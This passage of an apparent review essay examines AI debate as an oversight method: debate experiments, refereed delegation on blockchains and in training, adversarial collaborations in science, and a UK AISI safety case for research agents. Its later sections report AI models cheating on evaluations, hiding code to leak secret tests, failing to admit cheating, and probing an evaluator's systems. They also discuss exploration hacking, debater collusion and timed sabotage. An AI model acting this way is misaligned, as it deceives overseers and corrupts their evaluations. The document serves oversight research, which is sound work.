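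A further experiment measured Bob's ability to recognize flawed solutions separately from his ability to convince the judge. The researchers gave him fixed solutions from Alice and trained him with the true answers. He learned to label the solutions accurately as correct or incorrect, but he improved only slowly when his task was to convince the judge of the correct label. So Bob could recognize the flaws in these solutions but had trouble proving them to a weaker judge, a difficulty much like one that Barnes and Christiano had foreseen.

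It is still unclear whether Bob needs training. In work summarised by Kenton and colleagues, Gould and colleagues imitated training by generating many answers and critiques and keeping the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic made the answers more accurate, but selecting the strongest critiques added little. Kenton and colleagues found in early runs that a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice. The two findings may be compatible, because picking the best of several samples changes a model much less than thousands of training steps do, and a critic that copes with an untrained Alice may fail once she has learned to please the judge.

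According to Li and colleagues, developers already use a related method in large-scale training for mathematical reasoning, where one model criticises a proof and a second model criticises the criticism. This is still far from following one claim down a tree of subclaims.

### Recursion and the final check

The experiments differ mainly in who or what settles the debate.

| Experiment | Recursion | What settled the debate |
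|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, digits | No | An image classifier's reading of six revealed pixels |
| Khan and colleagues | No | The judge's reading of arguments about a hidden story |
| Carro and colleagues | No | A person's or a model's opinion after reading both sides |
| Elasky and colleagues | No | A weaker model's reading of the solution and the critique |
| Kenton and colleagues | No | Eight votes by a weaker model |
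| Guan and Hou | Yes, to a small depth | Several readings of the last sub-claim by larger models |

The pixels come closest to a real test because a debater could not forge them. In every other case a reader decided, and readers can be wrong or open to persuasion.

Even a reliable judge could not have settled the mathematics debates with a small final check, because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, whatever her reasoning. If Bob shows that her third step contains an error, the answer may still be right by luck, so the judge has to solve the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues accept that this removes some of the advantage debate has in theory.

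Guan and Hou did use recursion, but their final check was unreliable too. They used commercial models in place of a human judge because they thought anyone with basic reading skills could answer the questions. The resulting rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness. Computing requirements were another obstacle, since training their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, for 120 rounds took four days and about 200 gigabytes of graphics memory. They describe an ordinary recursive debate without probabilities as a baseline, but they report results only for trained and untrained versions of prover-estimator debate.

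None of these experiments measured obfuscated arguments. Elasky and colleagues say that the problem does not directly apply to their game. The better reason for this is that their debaters never split a claim, so there was no large argument in which to hide a flaw. The reason they give is that the theory assumes one argument and one rebuttal, but prover-estimator debate splits claims over many rounds. Bob also learned to label mathematics solutions accurately, which suggests that few of them contained flaws he couldn't find.

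### An experiment that would test the full method

No experiment described here combined recursion, a final check carried out by a machine, and flaws that the debaters might be unable to find. Computer programs would be a suitable subject, since running a function on a given input has a definite result. The test could go as follows:

1. The researchers collect working programs that are too long for the judge to read and plant one bug in half of them. They record where each bug is.
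2. Alice argues that a program does what it should. She splits this claim into claims about its components, then about single functions, then about what a function returns on particular inputs.
3. In each round, Bob picks the part to dispute.
4. At the end, a machine runs the disputed function on the disputed input, and a rule that both sides accepted at the start turns the result into a verdict.

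Three comparisons would show which part of the method matters. In the first, the judge has no debaters and chooses what to run, with the same number of runs. In the second, Bob names an input immediately, without splitting the claim. In the third, the debaters split the claim as before, but the judge reads the last sub-claim and gives an opinion instead of running anything. If recursion with a machine check did no better than the second version, a single good critique would be enough without the tree. Elasky and colleagues' result with rebuttals suggests this could happen for programs short enough to read, so the experiment would need programs much longer than competition solutions.

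Because the researchers know where each bug is, they could also measure obfuscation directly. Suppose Alice splits each claim into eight parts over three rounds, which gives 512 final sub-claims, only one of them false. If Bob guesses, he will reach the false one about once in 512 debates. Over 200 debates about faulty programs, he would succeed less than once on average, compared with about ten times if he could find the bug in just one debate out of twenty. If Bob can tell that the program is faulty but succeeds no more often than a guesser, he is facing an obfuscated argument.

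The researchers could then train both debaters and repeat the count during training. If Bob's success rate falls while Alice wins more debates about faulty programs, training has taught her to hide flaws. None of the trials so far could have detected this. The researchers would also have to report how often true claims lose, since Barnes saw that as the main harm of obfuscation. Without that figure, a judge who rejects every complicated argument would look very safe.

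A second set of programs could test the remedies based on stability. For some programs, Alice would have to show that every part works, and for others that most of several independent pieces of evidence point the same way. Under Li and colleagues' rules, a Bob who picks parts at random, with suitable weights, should catch a false claim of the second kind far more often than one of the first. It is not known whether Alice can find such independent evidence for real programs.

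Guan and Hou recommend starting with sub-claims that a program can check, such as whether a quotation appears in a text, and moving on only when the rewards are steady. The next step would be to measure, before any training, whether a model's sub-claims are related to the claim above them. In Guan and Hou's own debates, the sub-claims were often unrelated to that claim.

A machine check would prevent some of the tricks that Bob learned in the mathematics experiment, because capital letters and invented quotations can't change what a function returns. Debaters could still word the last sub-claim so that the result seems to settle more than it does.

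## How far one experiment settles a dispute in science and in computing

How much a result settles depends on what both sides accepted before they saw it. Two parties who disagree about the output of a computer program can agree in advance on the program, its input and the rules of arithmetic. Rerunning a single instruction is then enough to settle the dispute. Scientists have designed tests together with their opponents, but the side that does badly can usually blame something in the test.

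### Two servers and a weak referee

A client that needs to run a program too large for its own computer can pay others to run it. If the client hired five servers and took the majority answer, three dishonest servers could impose a wrong result. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) showed how the client can get the right answer as long as one server is honest.

If all the servers return the same answer, the client accepts it, because the honest one must have returned it too. If two answers differ, a referee, who may be the client, must determine which is wrong. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verde* that because the two servers started from the same state and ended in different ones, their computations must diverge at some step. The referee finds that step by repeated halving, as in the midpoint protocol, and reruns it.

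At each midpoint, the servers can send a hash, a short code computed from the contents of their memory, instead of the contents themselves. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different states with the same hash, so a server can't claim later that it meant some other state. The vague midpoints that helped liars in the analysis by Barnes and colleagues are therefore impossible here, and the referee doesn't need cross-examination.

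Canetti, Riva and Rothblum also built Quin, a prototype that ran ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers, and reported that it was efficient for both the servers and the client.

### Ten billion dollars and one instruction

The best-known use of this method is on blockchains, ledgers that many computers maintain together. Computing on a large blockchain such as Ethereum is expensive because all the participating computers repeat the same work. Arbitrum, a system built on top of Ethereum, runs transactions elsewhere and posts only the claimed result. Whoever posts a claim also deposits a stake, money they can lose if the claim is false. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes the dispute game that Arbitrum launched in 2020. Daria claims that a certain number of instructions lead from an agreed starting state to a particular final state, and Charlie challenges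 her. They follow the midpoint protocol, except that Daria posts only a hash of each midpoint. When one instruction is left, Daria submits a proof that she ran it correctly, and she wins if a program on Ethereum finds the proof valid. Otherwise, Charlie wins.

The deployed version splits the disputed stretch into more than two parts in each round. With 32 parts, a dispute over a trillion instructions takes eight rounds instead of forty.

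Each player has a clock, as in chess, and loses if it runs out. An attacker may be able to keep an opponent's moves off Ethereum for a while, so each clock has to allow about a week for this, plus the few hours that the moves take. An honest player with enough time wins every challenge it takes part in.

But in the original game, a player could lose even though its claim was true. Suppose an attacker has ten accounts and uses one to back a false claim and the other nine to back the true one. The nine can lose to the first on purpose, one after another and as slowly as possible. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that such an attack could delay the result by about two clock periods per account, or roughly twenty weeks with ten accounts. Arbitrum therefore let only a short list of approved parties take part. Barnes pointed out the same weakness in debate, where a win is evidence for a claim only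 if the loser played reasonably.

BoLD, the replacement that Alvarez and colleagues designed, requires players to commit to the whole history of the computation, not only its final state. Each split then has only one correct answer, so an honest player can take over a correct claim from anyone, including someone who meant to lose. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) gives 12 February 2025 as the date of the switch. It estimates that an attacker who got a false claim accepted might steal about $10 billion, while an honest party needs at most about 60 transactions to defend the true claim.

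### Narrowing a training run to one operation

Arun and colleagues, most of them at the company Gensyn AI, adapted the method to the training of neural networks. A client gives two trainers the same starting model, data and settings. A lazy trainer might stop early, and a malicious one might insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. If the two final models differ, the referee narrows the dispute in two phases.

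In the first phase, the referee looks for the training step where the two runs diverged. Each trainer has saved its model at regular intervals and sends a hash of each copy. The referee finds the first interval that ends in different hashes, and the trainers rerun only that interval, saving more often. The search then repeats within that interval. With 20 saved copies at each level, the trainers repeat less than 6% of the training. With 100 copies they repeat about 1%, but storing them takes several terabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters.

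In the second phase, the referee looks inside that step, which is a long sequence of operations such as matrix multiplications. The trainers hash the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the referee finds the first one where their records differ. What happens next depends on the difference:

- If the trainers disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee checks the client's specification.
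- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to a state or an earlier operation that both trainers accept.
- If they agree on the operation and its inputs but not on its output, the referee runs it.

Running one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Settling a training dispute by comparing hashes assumes that honest trainers get exactly the same numbers, which isn't true of ordinary hardware. Computers round the result of every addition, so adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in a different order can change the last digit. Different graphics chips add numbers in different orders, and a single changed digit produces a completely different hash. An honest trainer could then lose the dispute because of its hardware, or a dishonest one could blame its hardware for a wrong result.

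Arun and colleagues removed this excuse by writing a software library, RepOps, that fixes the order of the additions. It made training a 1-billion-parameter model 67% slower on one chip and 374% slower on a chip with less memory. The published timings cover RepOps and the hashing, but not a complete dispute. So far RepOps works only with 32-bit numbers and on one chip at a time, whereas developers train large models on many chips at once. The alternative is a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the program correctly, which takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program.

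The referee still needs at least one honest trainer. If both trainers cheat in different ways, the referee will expose one and accept the other's wrong model. The referee also checks only whether a trainer followed the client's instructions, so if the client chose bad data, an honest trainer will produce a bad model and win the dispute.

### Why nobody can hide the flaw

Obfuscated arguments don't arise in these disputes because the honest party has run the whole program. It knows the correct state at every midpoint, so it can always tell which half contains the first difference. In the dispute about RSA-2048, the honest debater knew that the number had factors but couldn't tell which range contained one.

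The liar also cannot choose how the problem is divided, because the program fixes the order of the steps, and each step has one correct result that anyone can compute from the step before. A dishonest debater arguing in ordinary language can introduce a sub-claim that neither side can evaluate, such as proposition A in Barnes and Christiano's construction. A trainer who tried this would be adding an operation that is not in the specification, and the referee would see it.

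Refereed delegation saves work only for the referee, because at least two parties, including the honest one, run the entire program. The simplest protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which the debaters write out a full transcript, has the same limit. Refereed delegation therefore can't help with a question that nobody has enough computing power to work through. The original hope was that debate could handle such questions by reaching one leaf of a tree too large to write out, but this remains unproven in practice.

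### Happiness and income

Researchers who disagree about the world have no program to rerun, but they can agree on what evidence would count before they look at it. This is called adversarial collaboration. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman originated the idea, in which the opposing sides work with a third-party mediator.

Kahneman took part in an adversarial collaboration about income and happiness. In 2010, he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021, the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth found that it keeps rising well beyond $200,000. The studies measured happiness differently. Kahneman and Deaton used more than 450,000 survey responses to yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether the person had smiled a lot. Killingsworth's 33,391 participants, all employed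 adults in the US, rated how they felt at random moments on a continuous scale, which produced 1.7 million reports.

Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, report how the two opponents resolved the conflict, with Mellers as facilitator. Deaton did not take part. The two opponents did not run a new experiment. They agreed that Killingsworth's measure was better and that his data should also show the levelling-off if it was real. They suspected that it applied only to an unhappy minority. Before looking for it, they adjusted the old income threshold for inflation and settled on $100,000.

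For the least happy 15%, the slope of happiness against the logarithm of income was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, too small to distinguish from zero. In the middle of the range, happiness rose steadily at all incomes, and among the happiest people it rose faster above $100,000. Kahneman accepted that his yes-or-no questions had measured unhappiness, because they could not separate fairly happy people from very happy ones. Killingsworth accepted that, by looking only at averages, he had missed the different pattern among the unhappiest people. The whole effect is small, with median happiness about five points higher on a 100-point scale at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000.

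The opponents now agree, but the question is still open. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the collaborators took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study and never estimated it from the new data. They also fitted two separate lines, which allowed happiness to jump at the threshold. When Arslan estimated the curve's shape from the data, a straight line did about as well as a bent one. The data are consistent with happiness levelling off above $200,000, but few participants earned that much.

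Arslan's analysis doesn't revive the original dispute, since average happiness still rises with income. It is still unclear whether the curve bends for the unhappiest fifth of people, and at what income. The collaboration narrowed the disagreement to this question, as a round of debate is supposed to, but answering it will take more data.

### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium prepared its test far more thoroughly, but the two sides still did not reach an agreement. In 2018, the researchers began planning how to test two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience (The New York Times, 2025). According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a network influence one another as a whole, and its main site is probably the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory, consciousness arises when the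 brain broadcasts information, in a burst of activity known as ignition, across a wide network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), proponents of both theories wrote down their predictions, the criteria for passing or failing, and how they would interpret each outcome. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. Some lay in brain scanners, others had sensors around the head that detect magnetic fields, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes already implanted in the brain.

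| What the researchers tested | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the brain represents what a person sees | Back of the cortex, as predicted. Activity there distinguished faces from objects with over 95% accuracy | Prefrontal cortex, only in part. Accuracy was about 70% for faces and objects, with no trace of which face or object it was |
| How long the activity lasts | As long as the image, as predicted, though not for its orientation | The predicted burst when the image appeared, but none when it disappeared |
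| Which areas synchronise | Lasting synchrony within the back of the cortex did not appear | The planned measure found no predicted link with the prefrontal cortex, but a later, exploratory one did |

Both theories therefore failed on some points that their own proponents had called important. The neutral researchers gave no verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence. Proponents of integrated information theory said the results corroborated their view that the back of the cortex is enough for consciousness. The preprint *GNW theoretical framework* argues that several analyses validate key predictions of the workspace theory, including the burst after an image appears.

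Killingsworth and Kahneman could each be right about part of the population, so each could accept the result without giving up much of his position. The consciousness theories, by contrast, contradict each other. The experiment also tested only their claims about where and when activity occurs in the brain, because nobody can yet directly test the theories' mathematical or computational core. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged beforehand that a theorist could respond to bad results by changing the claim about the brain and keeping the core.

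### Blaming an assumption

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described this problem in 1906. A hypothesis yields a prediction only together with background assumptions, such as that the instruments work and nothing else interferes. If H is the hypothesis, A the assumptions and E the predicted result, then H and A together imply E. If E does not occur, at least one of H and A is false, but the result does not show which.

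When a prediction fails, it can be right to blame an assumption rather than the theory. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction. Some astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, but none was found, and Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the discrepancy. In both cases, the first observation showed only that the theory or an assumption was wrong, and astronomers needed further observations to tell which.

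The proponents of integrated information theory could reasonably blame the assumption that the electrodes covered the relevant areas well enough. Only 12 of the implanted electrodes were in the early visual areas where the theory's proponents expected lasting synchrony, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. The proponents also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted, and objected that the analysis included electrodes that the agreed plan excluded. Ferrante and colleagues report that the stricter selection gave similar results, which answers the last objection but not the one about coverage.

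The missing burst is harder to excuse. The same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the image appeared, and visual areas responded when it disappeared. The equipment could evidently detect such signals, so a defender cannot easily blame it for the missing burst.

A debate could make such an assumption the next sub-claim:

1. Before the test, both debaters state which result would count for which side and what the test takes for granted.
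2. After the test, the loser either concedes or names one assumption that it says failed.
3. That assumption becomes the subject of the next round, and the debaters narrow it down to a check that doesn't depend on it.
4. If the assumption holds, the first result stands.

In the pull-request example, the judge might run the disputed function and get the wrong value. The coding debater could reply that the test machine was configured differently from the live system. The judge can then compare the two configurations, and the reviewer wins if they match. For the consciousness experiment, the researchers could add an artificial signal of known strength to the recordings and see whether 12 electrodes are enough to detect it. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) take a further step of this kind in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*,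 which sets out a test in monkeys and mice, where researchers can place electrodes more freely.

Refereed delegation avoids the problem by settling the assumptions first. The client specifies the program and the data, and RepOps prevents either party from blaming the hardware for a different result. In empirical disputes, the assumptions can rarely all be settled beforehand, so a losing debater may be able to blame one after another. Requiring debaters to list their assumptions before the test would limit this, but it would also penalize an honest debater who overlooked one.

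The rule doesn't help if nobody can check the assumption. The debaters can then only guess whether H or A is false, like the honest debater in the formal-logic example. A dishonest debater could deliberately choose a test whose failure would be hard to explain.

### What a single result is worth

Even with sound assumptions, an experiment can give the wrong answer by chance. Researchers often design a study to have 80% power, meaning it detects a real effect 80% of the time, and accept a 5% risk of a false positive. The chance that a positive result is correct also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand.

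Suppose a test comes out positive for 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If 500 of 1,000 claims are true, the test is positive for 400 true claims and 25 false ones, so a positive result raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 94%. If only 100 of the 1,000 are true, the test is positive for 80 true claims and 45 false ones, so a positive result raises the probability from 10% to only 64%.

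The last column of the table accounts for Duhem's problem by including a hypothetical 20% chance that a background assumption is wrong, in which case the result is no more informative than a coin toss.

| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | After a positive result, with a doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 17% | 84% |
| 10% | 64% | 2% | 37% |

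If the test rests on a doubtful assumption, an unlikely claim is still probably false after it passes. If the debaters then check the assumption and it holds, the probability that the claim is true goes back up to 64%. A second positive result from an independent test would raise it to about 97%. Repeating the same test under the same faulty assumption would add much less, and this also limits what repeated measurements can settle in the formal protocol for random oracles.

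A debater who can choose among tests can also exploit chance. Suppose a dishonest debater runs five independent tests of a false claim, each with a 5% false-positive rate, and shows the judge only a positive result. The chance of getting at least one is 23%, and an AI agent could easily run far more than five tests. Agreeing on the test beforehand prevents this, provided the judge can see every run.

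A judge who only declares a winner discards most of this information. In training, a dishonest debater would receive the full reward for each false claim that passed, whether the result had made the claim 94% or 64% likely. The scoring rules of Barnes and Christiano would let debaters state such probabilities, but the judge would still have to estimate how plausible the claim was at the start, and people who disagree about the claim are likely to disagree about that too.

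The final check also supports the main claim only through the steps that connect them. When two servers dispute a computation, those steps are exact, so an error in one instruction settles the dispute even after forty rounds. In an empirical debate, each step may be uncertain. If the result makes the last sub-claim 94% likely, and two further inferences each have an independent 90% chance of being sound, the whole chain has only about a 76% chance of holding.

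## Using debate to oversee AI research agents

A losing debater can often blame a bad result on a background assumption. Judging is harder still if a debater also ran the experiment, as an AI research agent would, because an agent trying to mislead its developers could fake data, design a misleading experiment or leave a bug in the code.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how a developer might use debate to prevent this. A safety case gives the reasons, with evidence for each, to believe that a system is safe where its developer plans to use it. This sketch is hypothetical, so the researchers wrote the argument a developer would have to make and noted which evidence doesn't exist yet.

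### The agent and the four claims

The agent in the sketch is slightly better than people at AI research, and its developers use it for questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection. The developers send it a question, it uses the machines however it likes for perhaps 12 hours, and it sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. A second copy of the agent discusses research plans with staff but can't run code. That copy would need a separate but similar argument, covering risks such as persuasion and blackmail.

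The developer trains the agent with a debate game, and the researchers had prover-estimator debate in mind. Their argument then makes four claims:

1. The agent has learned to play the game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of errors.
3. That share stays small while the agent is at work.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

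The researchers define honesty as giving correct answers, so they don't need to establish what the agent intends.

### Whether the agent plays as well as it can

The first claim needs a proof that good players exist within realistic computing limits, and evidence that training has produced them. If the rewards have stopped rising, the agent may have reached its best play or may be holding back.

Reinforcement learning only strengthens behaviour that a model tries out. If Bob never points out a certain kind of flaw, he never earns a reward for it, and his rewards level off as if he had nothing left to learn. Researchers call this exploration hacking when a model does it deliberately to influence its training. The sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee: evidence that strategies the model hasn't tried wouldn't earn it substantially more reward. Such a guarantee would also help against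 collusion, since Bob gives up a reward when he keeps quiet about Alice's mistake.

Nobody knows how to obtain a robust guarantee that a model isn't holding back. One idea is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back. Another idea is to use the best of many answers from a trusted model as a lower bound on what more exploration should find. Jang, Falck and colleagues showed in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) that language models fine-tuned to hold back can resist later reinforcement learning, though monitoring detected the simple forms they studied.

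A commenter on UK AISI's forum post of the sketch thought this requirement hid most of the difficulty. In the worst case, the model might know a password that people could check but that it would never produce by trial and error. Training would have to make it reveal even that password, which the commenter considered almost as hard as aligning the model. The commenter also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, so developers wouldn't know when they had trained enough.

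### From good play to correct answers

Developers can't check the second claim by comparing the agent's answers with the truth, because they need debate for exactly the questions they can't answer. The researchers split the claim into two steps:

- Debate gives nearly the same answers as expanding the whole argument tree and having a judge assess every leaf.
- The expanded tree gives mostly true answers.

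Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to the first step, and the researchers rely on prover-estimator debate to address them. That protocol needs stable arguments, but they left the space for evidence of stability blank.

The second step could fail because knowledge gained from experience, such as a researcher's sense that a plan is bad, may not fit into step-by-step arguments. A debater could also change the meaning of a word between sub-claims. Cross-examination penalizes this but prover-estimator debate doesn't, and the researchers hope someone will combine the two.

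The judge in the sketch is a model that imitates human judgement. The developer therefore needs evidence that people judge the sub-claims well enough and that the model imitates those people faithfully. Trial debates in mathematics could show how often people are right, but the results may not carry over to questions without a known answer. The model could also misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the agent. The researchers expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument.

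### Keeping the error rate down at work

An agent may behave differently once deployed than in training, because the questions change or because it behaved well only to avoid being retrained. The sketch addresses this with online training, which continues while the agent is in use. A debate assesses every action, for instance on whether it is the right next step, and the developer updates the model at regular intervals. The evidence for the third claim would be that these updates come often enough and reach every copy of the model.

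Online training corrects errors only after they happen, so the agent must work in a low-stakes setting, where a few decisions can do only a little damage. If ρ is the most damage one decision can do and k is the number of decisions between updates, then ρk must be small compared with everything at stake. For example, if the worst decision wastes $1,000 of computing time and the developer updates the model every 100 decisions, the agent can waste at most $100,000 between updates. The setting isn't low-stakes if one decision could let the agent copy itself to an outside server, because the developer may be unable to undo that.

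For the fourth claim, the researchers assume that the agent uses every remaining error to do as much harm as it can. The developer then estimates how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage needs 30 bad actions in one run. The average run has 10 bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is less than one in a million.

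A scheming agent could choose when to make its errors. It could behave perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth, and its average error rate would still be 1%. The developer therefore needs a limit on the errors in each run as well as on the average.

As a further safeguard, a version of the model trained as a checker debates the finished paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had a 20% chance of passing each debate, it would pass five independent debates about 0.03% of the time. The debates aren't independent if the judge tends to miss a certain kind of flaw, because it would probably miss that flaw every time.

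A paper can also mislead without containing a false statement, and the researchers concede that questions such as "are there untrue claims in this paper?" might not catch this. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* studies the problem mathematically, using debate rules in which Alice states a probability at every step. Because the judge has to tolerate small errors, Alice can shift her probabilities slightly and still win. These shifts can convey information about a matter the judge wasn't asked to assess, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The proposed remedy, which looks for errors that persist in the same direction over many rounds, reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it.

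One of the researchers agreed in the forum discussion that the fourth claim is the weakest. The agent could persuade staff to relax the company's rules, or it might interfere with the online training inside the datacentre.

### One disputed result, down to one rerun

In the sketch, the imitated human judge decides the last sub-claim. When the dispute is about an experiment, the judge could order a rerun instead.

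Suppose the agent reports that a training change improves a model's accuracy by 2 points. It trained ten models, five in the usual way (the baseline) and five with the change. The runs in each group differ only in their seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72% | 73% | 72% | 73% | 65% | 71% |
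| With the change | 73% | 73% | 73% | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The debate could go as follows:

1. Alice claims that the change adds 2 points. She splits this into three sub-claims: the five changed runs are sound, the five baseline runs are sound, and the averages are correct.
2. Bob disputes the baseline runs and accepts the rest.
3. Alice states the settings and the score of each baseline run. Bob disputes only the fifth, saying that the agent trained it with a faulty setting.
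4. Alice replies that the fifth run used the same settings as the others and that its seed was unlucky.
5. The judge orders a rerun of the fifth baseline model with the standard settings and the recorded seed.

If the rerun scores 73%, the baseline average rises to 72.6% and the improvement shrinks from 2 points to 0.4. If it scores 65% again, Bob loses, even though the 2-point improvement still depends heavily on one unlucky seed. Bob would have done better to dispute whether five runs were enough.

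The judge could also order checks that use less compute or are more thorough. The compute estimates below assume that each training run takes eight hours on eight chips, or 64 chip-hours.

| Check | Who chooses it | Who runs it | Cost | How the agent could have tampered with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the averages from the log | Either debater | The judge | Seconds | By writing false scores in the log |
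| Score the saved fifth model again | Bob | Company staff | Minutes | By replacing the saved model or altering the scoring program |
| Train the fifth baseline model again | Bob | Company staff, on separate machines | 64 chip-hours | By hiding something in the training code or data |
| Repeat all ten runs with newly written code | The judge | Company staff | 640 chip-hours and the programming time | By contaminating any data the staff reuse |

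Bob should choose the run because he has a reason to pick the one most likely to expose a mistake. He should choose only after Alice's records are fixed, or she could alter them to suit his choice. The datacentre is reset after each run, so the developer has to copy the code, data, settings and saved models first. A hash of each file, as in refereed delegation, would show whether anyone changed it later.

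Staff should then do the rerun on machines the agent has never used. These machines need to be isolated because the agent's code might contain malware, which the sketch treats as a separate threat. The debaters must agree beforehand how close the new score has to be to the original, since different chips can round numbers differently.

Even an exact rerun can repeat the agent's tampering. Suppose the agent put some of the test questions in the training data for the changed runs. Training those models again would reproduce their scores even if the change itself did nothing. Bob would have to make the leak the next sub-claim, and staff could test it by scoring both groups of models on new questions.

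### Agents that cheat on tests

AI agents already try to cheat on the tests that measure them. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

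| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest, though all three come from the same set of attempts. METR considers none of them robust. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

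A debate that ends in a test needs a rule for when a debater tampers with the test. If the judge counts a tampered result as a success, debaters learn to tamper, but if the judge discards it, a debater who expects to lose can spoil the test to avoid a verdict. METR had a similar problem when it left out the cheating attempts, which left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The safest rule is probably that a debater loses if the judge finds it tampered with the test, provided its opponent can't plant the evidence. Planted evidence is a real risk when both debaters are copies of the agent that ran the experiment.

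The judge also has to detect the tampering. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which models had to find a hidden code in a simulated computer system without breaking certain rules. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. When a configuration mistake made one task impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, which set off a security alert.

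OpenAI reported "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its documentation for GPT-5.6, as R&D World notes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time.

Cheating to get a better score is different from sabotaging research on purpose. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed case. AISI cautions that the test might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when it is confident of success. A debate judge needs protection from both cheating and sabotage, since a false result misleads the company whatever the agent's motive.

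### What the researchers leave open

The researchers say that their argument is not strong with current techniques, and they list five areas for further work:

- **Better debate rules.** The rules should prevent obfuscated arguments without requiring stability, need less computing power, and let debaters block questions that people tend to get wrong.
- **Experiments.** Researchers need to find out whether training reaches good play, whether obfuscated arguments arise in practice, and what should count as one "action" in the datacentre.
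- **Exploration hacking.** The whole argument depends on preventing it, and little is known about how serious it is.
- **High-stakes settings.** Online training no longer helps if a single error can be catastrophic. One idea is to debate many candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out.
- **From honest answers to good conduct.** An agent that answers questions correctly may still act badly while doing research.

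*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for AI alignment depart too much from the longer tradition of safety cases in other industries. Its main criticism is that AI researchers tend to write them to justify a finished system, while engineers in those industries use them to reduce risks throughout a system's life. The debate sketch partly meets this criticism because it specifies the training method and calls for training to continue during use.

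Bowkis and three of the sketch's four researchers later argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the agents' research could mislead even if the agents weren't scheming. Agents trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Some of these mistakes may also be unlike human ones. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

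*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) avoids part of this problem by choosing tasks where benchmarks fixed in advance determine whether a method works. In that study, agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 improved several safety scores while largely preserving the models' general ability. Using benchmarks reduces the role of human opinion, but they have to be kept out of the agents' reach, and someone still has to decide whether a better score means a safer model.

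That decision usually rests on many results, and debate is poor at combining them. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next model isn't scheming, and all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 10% chance that all ten papers fail together, and a hundred more papers based on it wouldn't lower that chance. A judge could have every paper's experiments rerun, find every number correct, and still be far too confident that the model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing debate rules have no satisfactory way to combine evidence linked like this.
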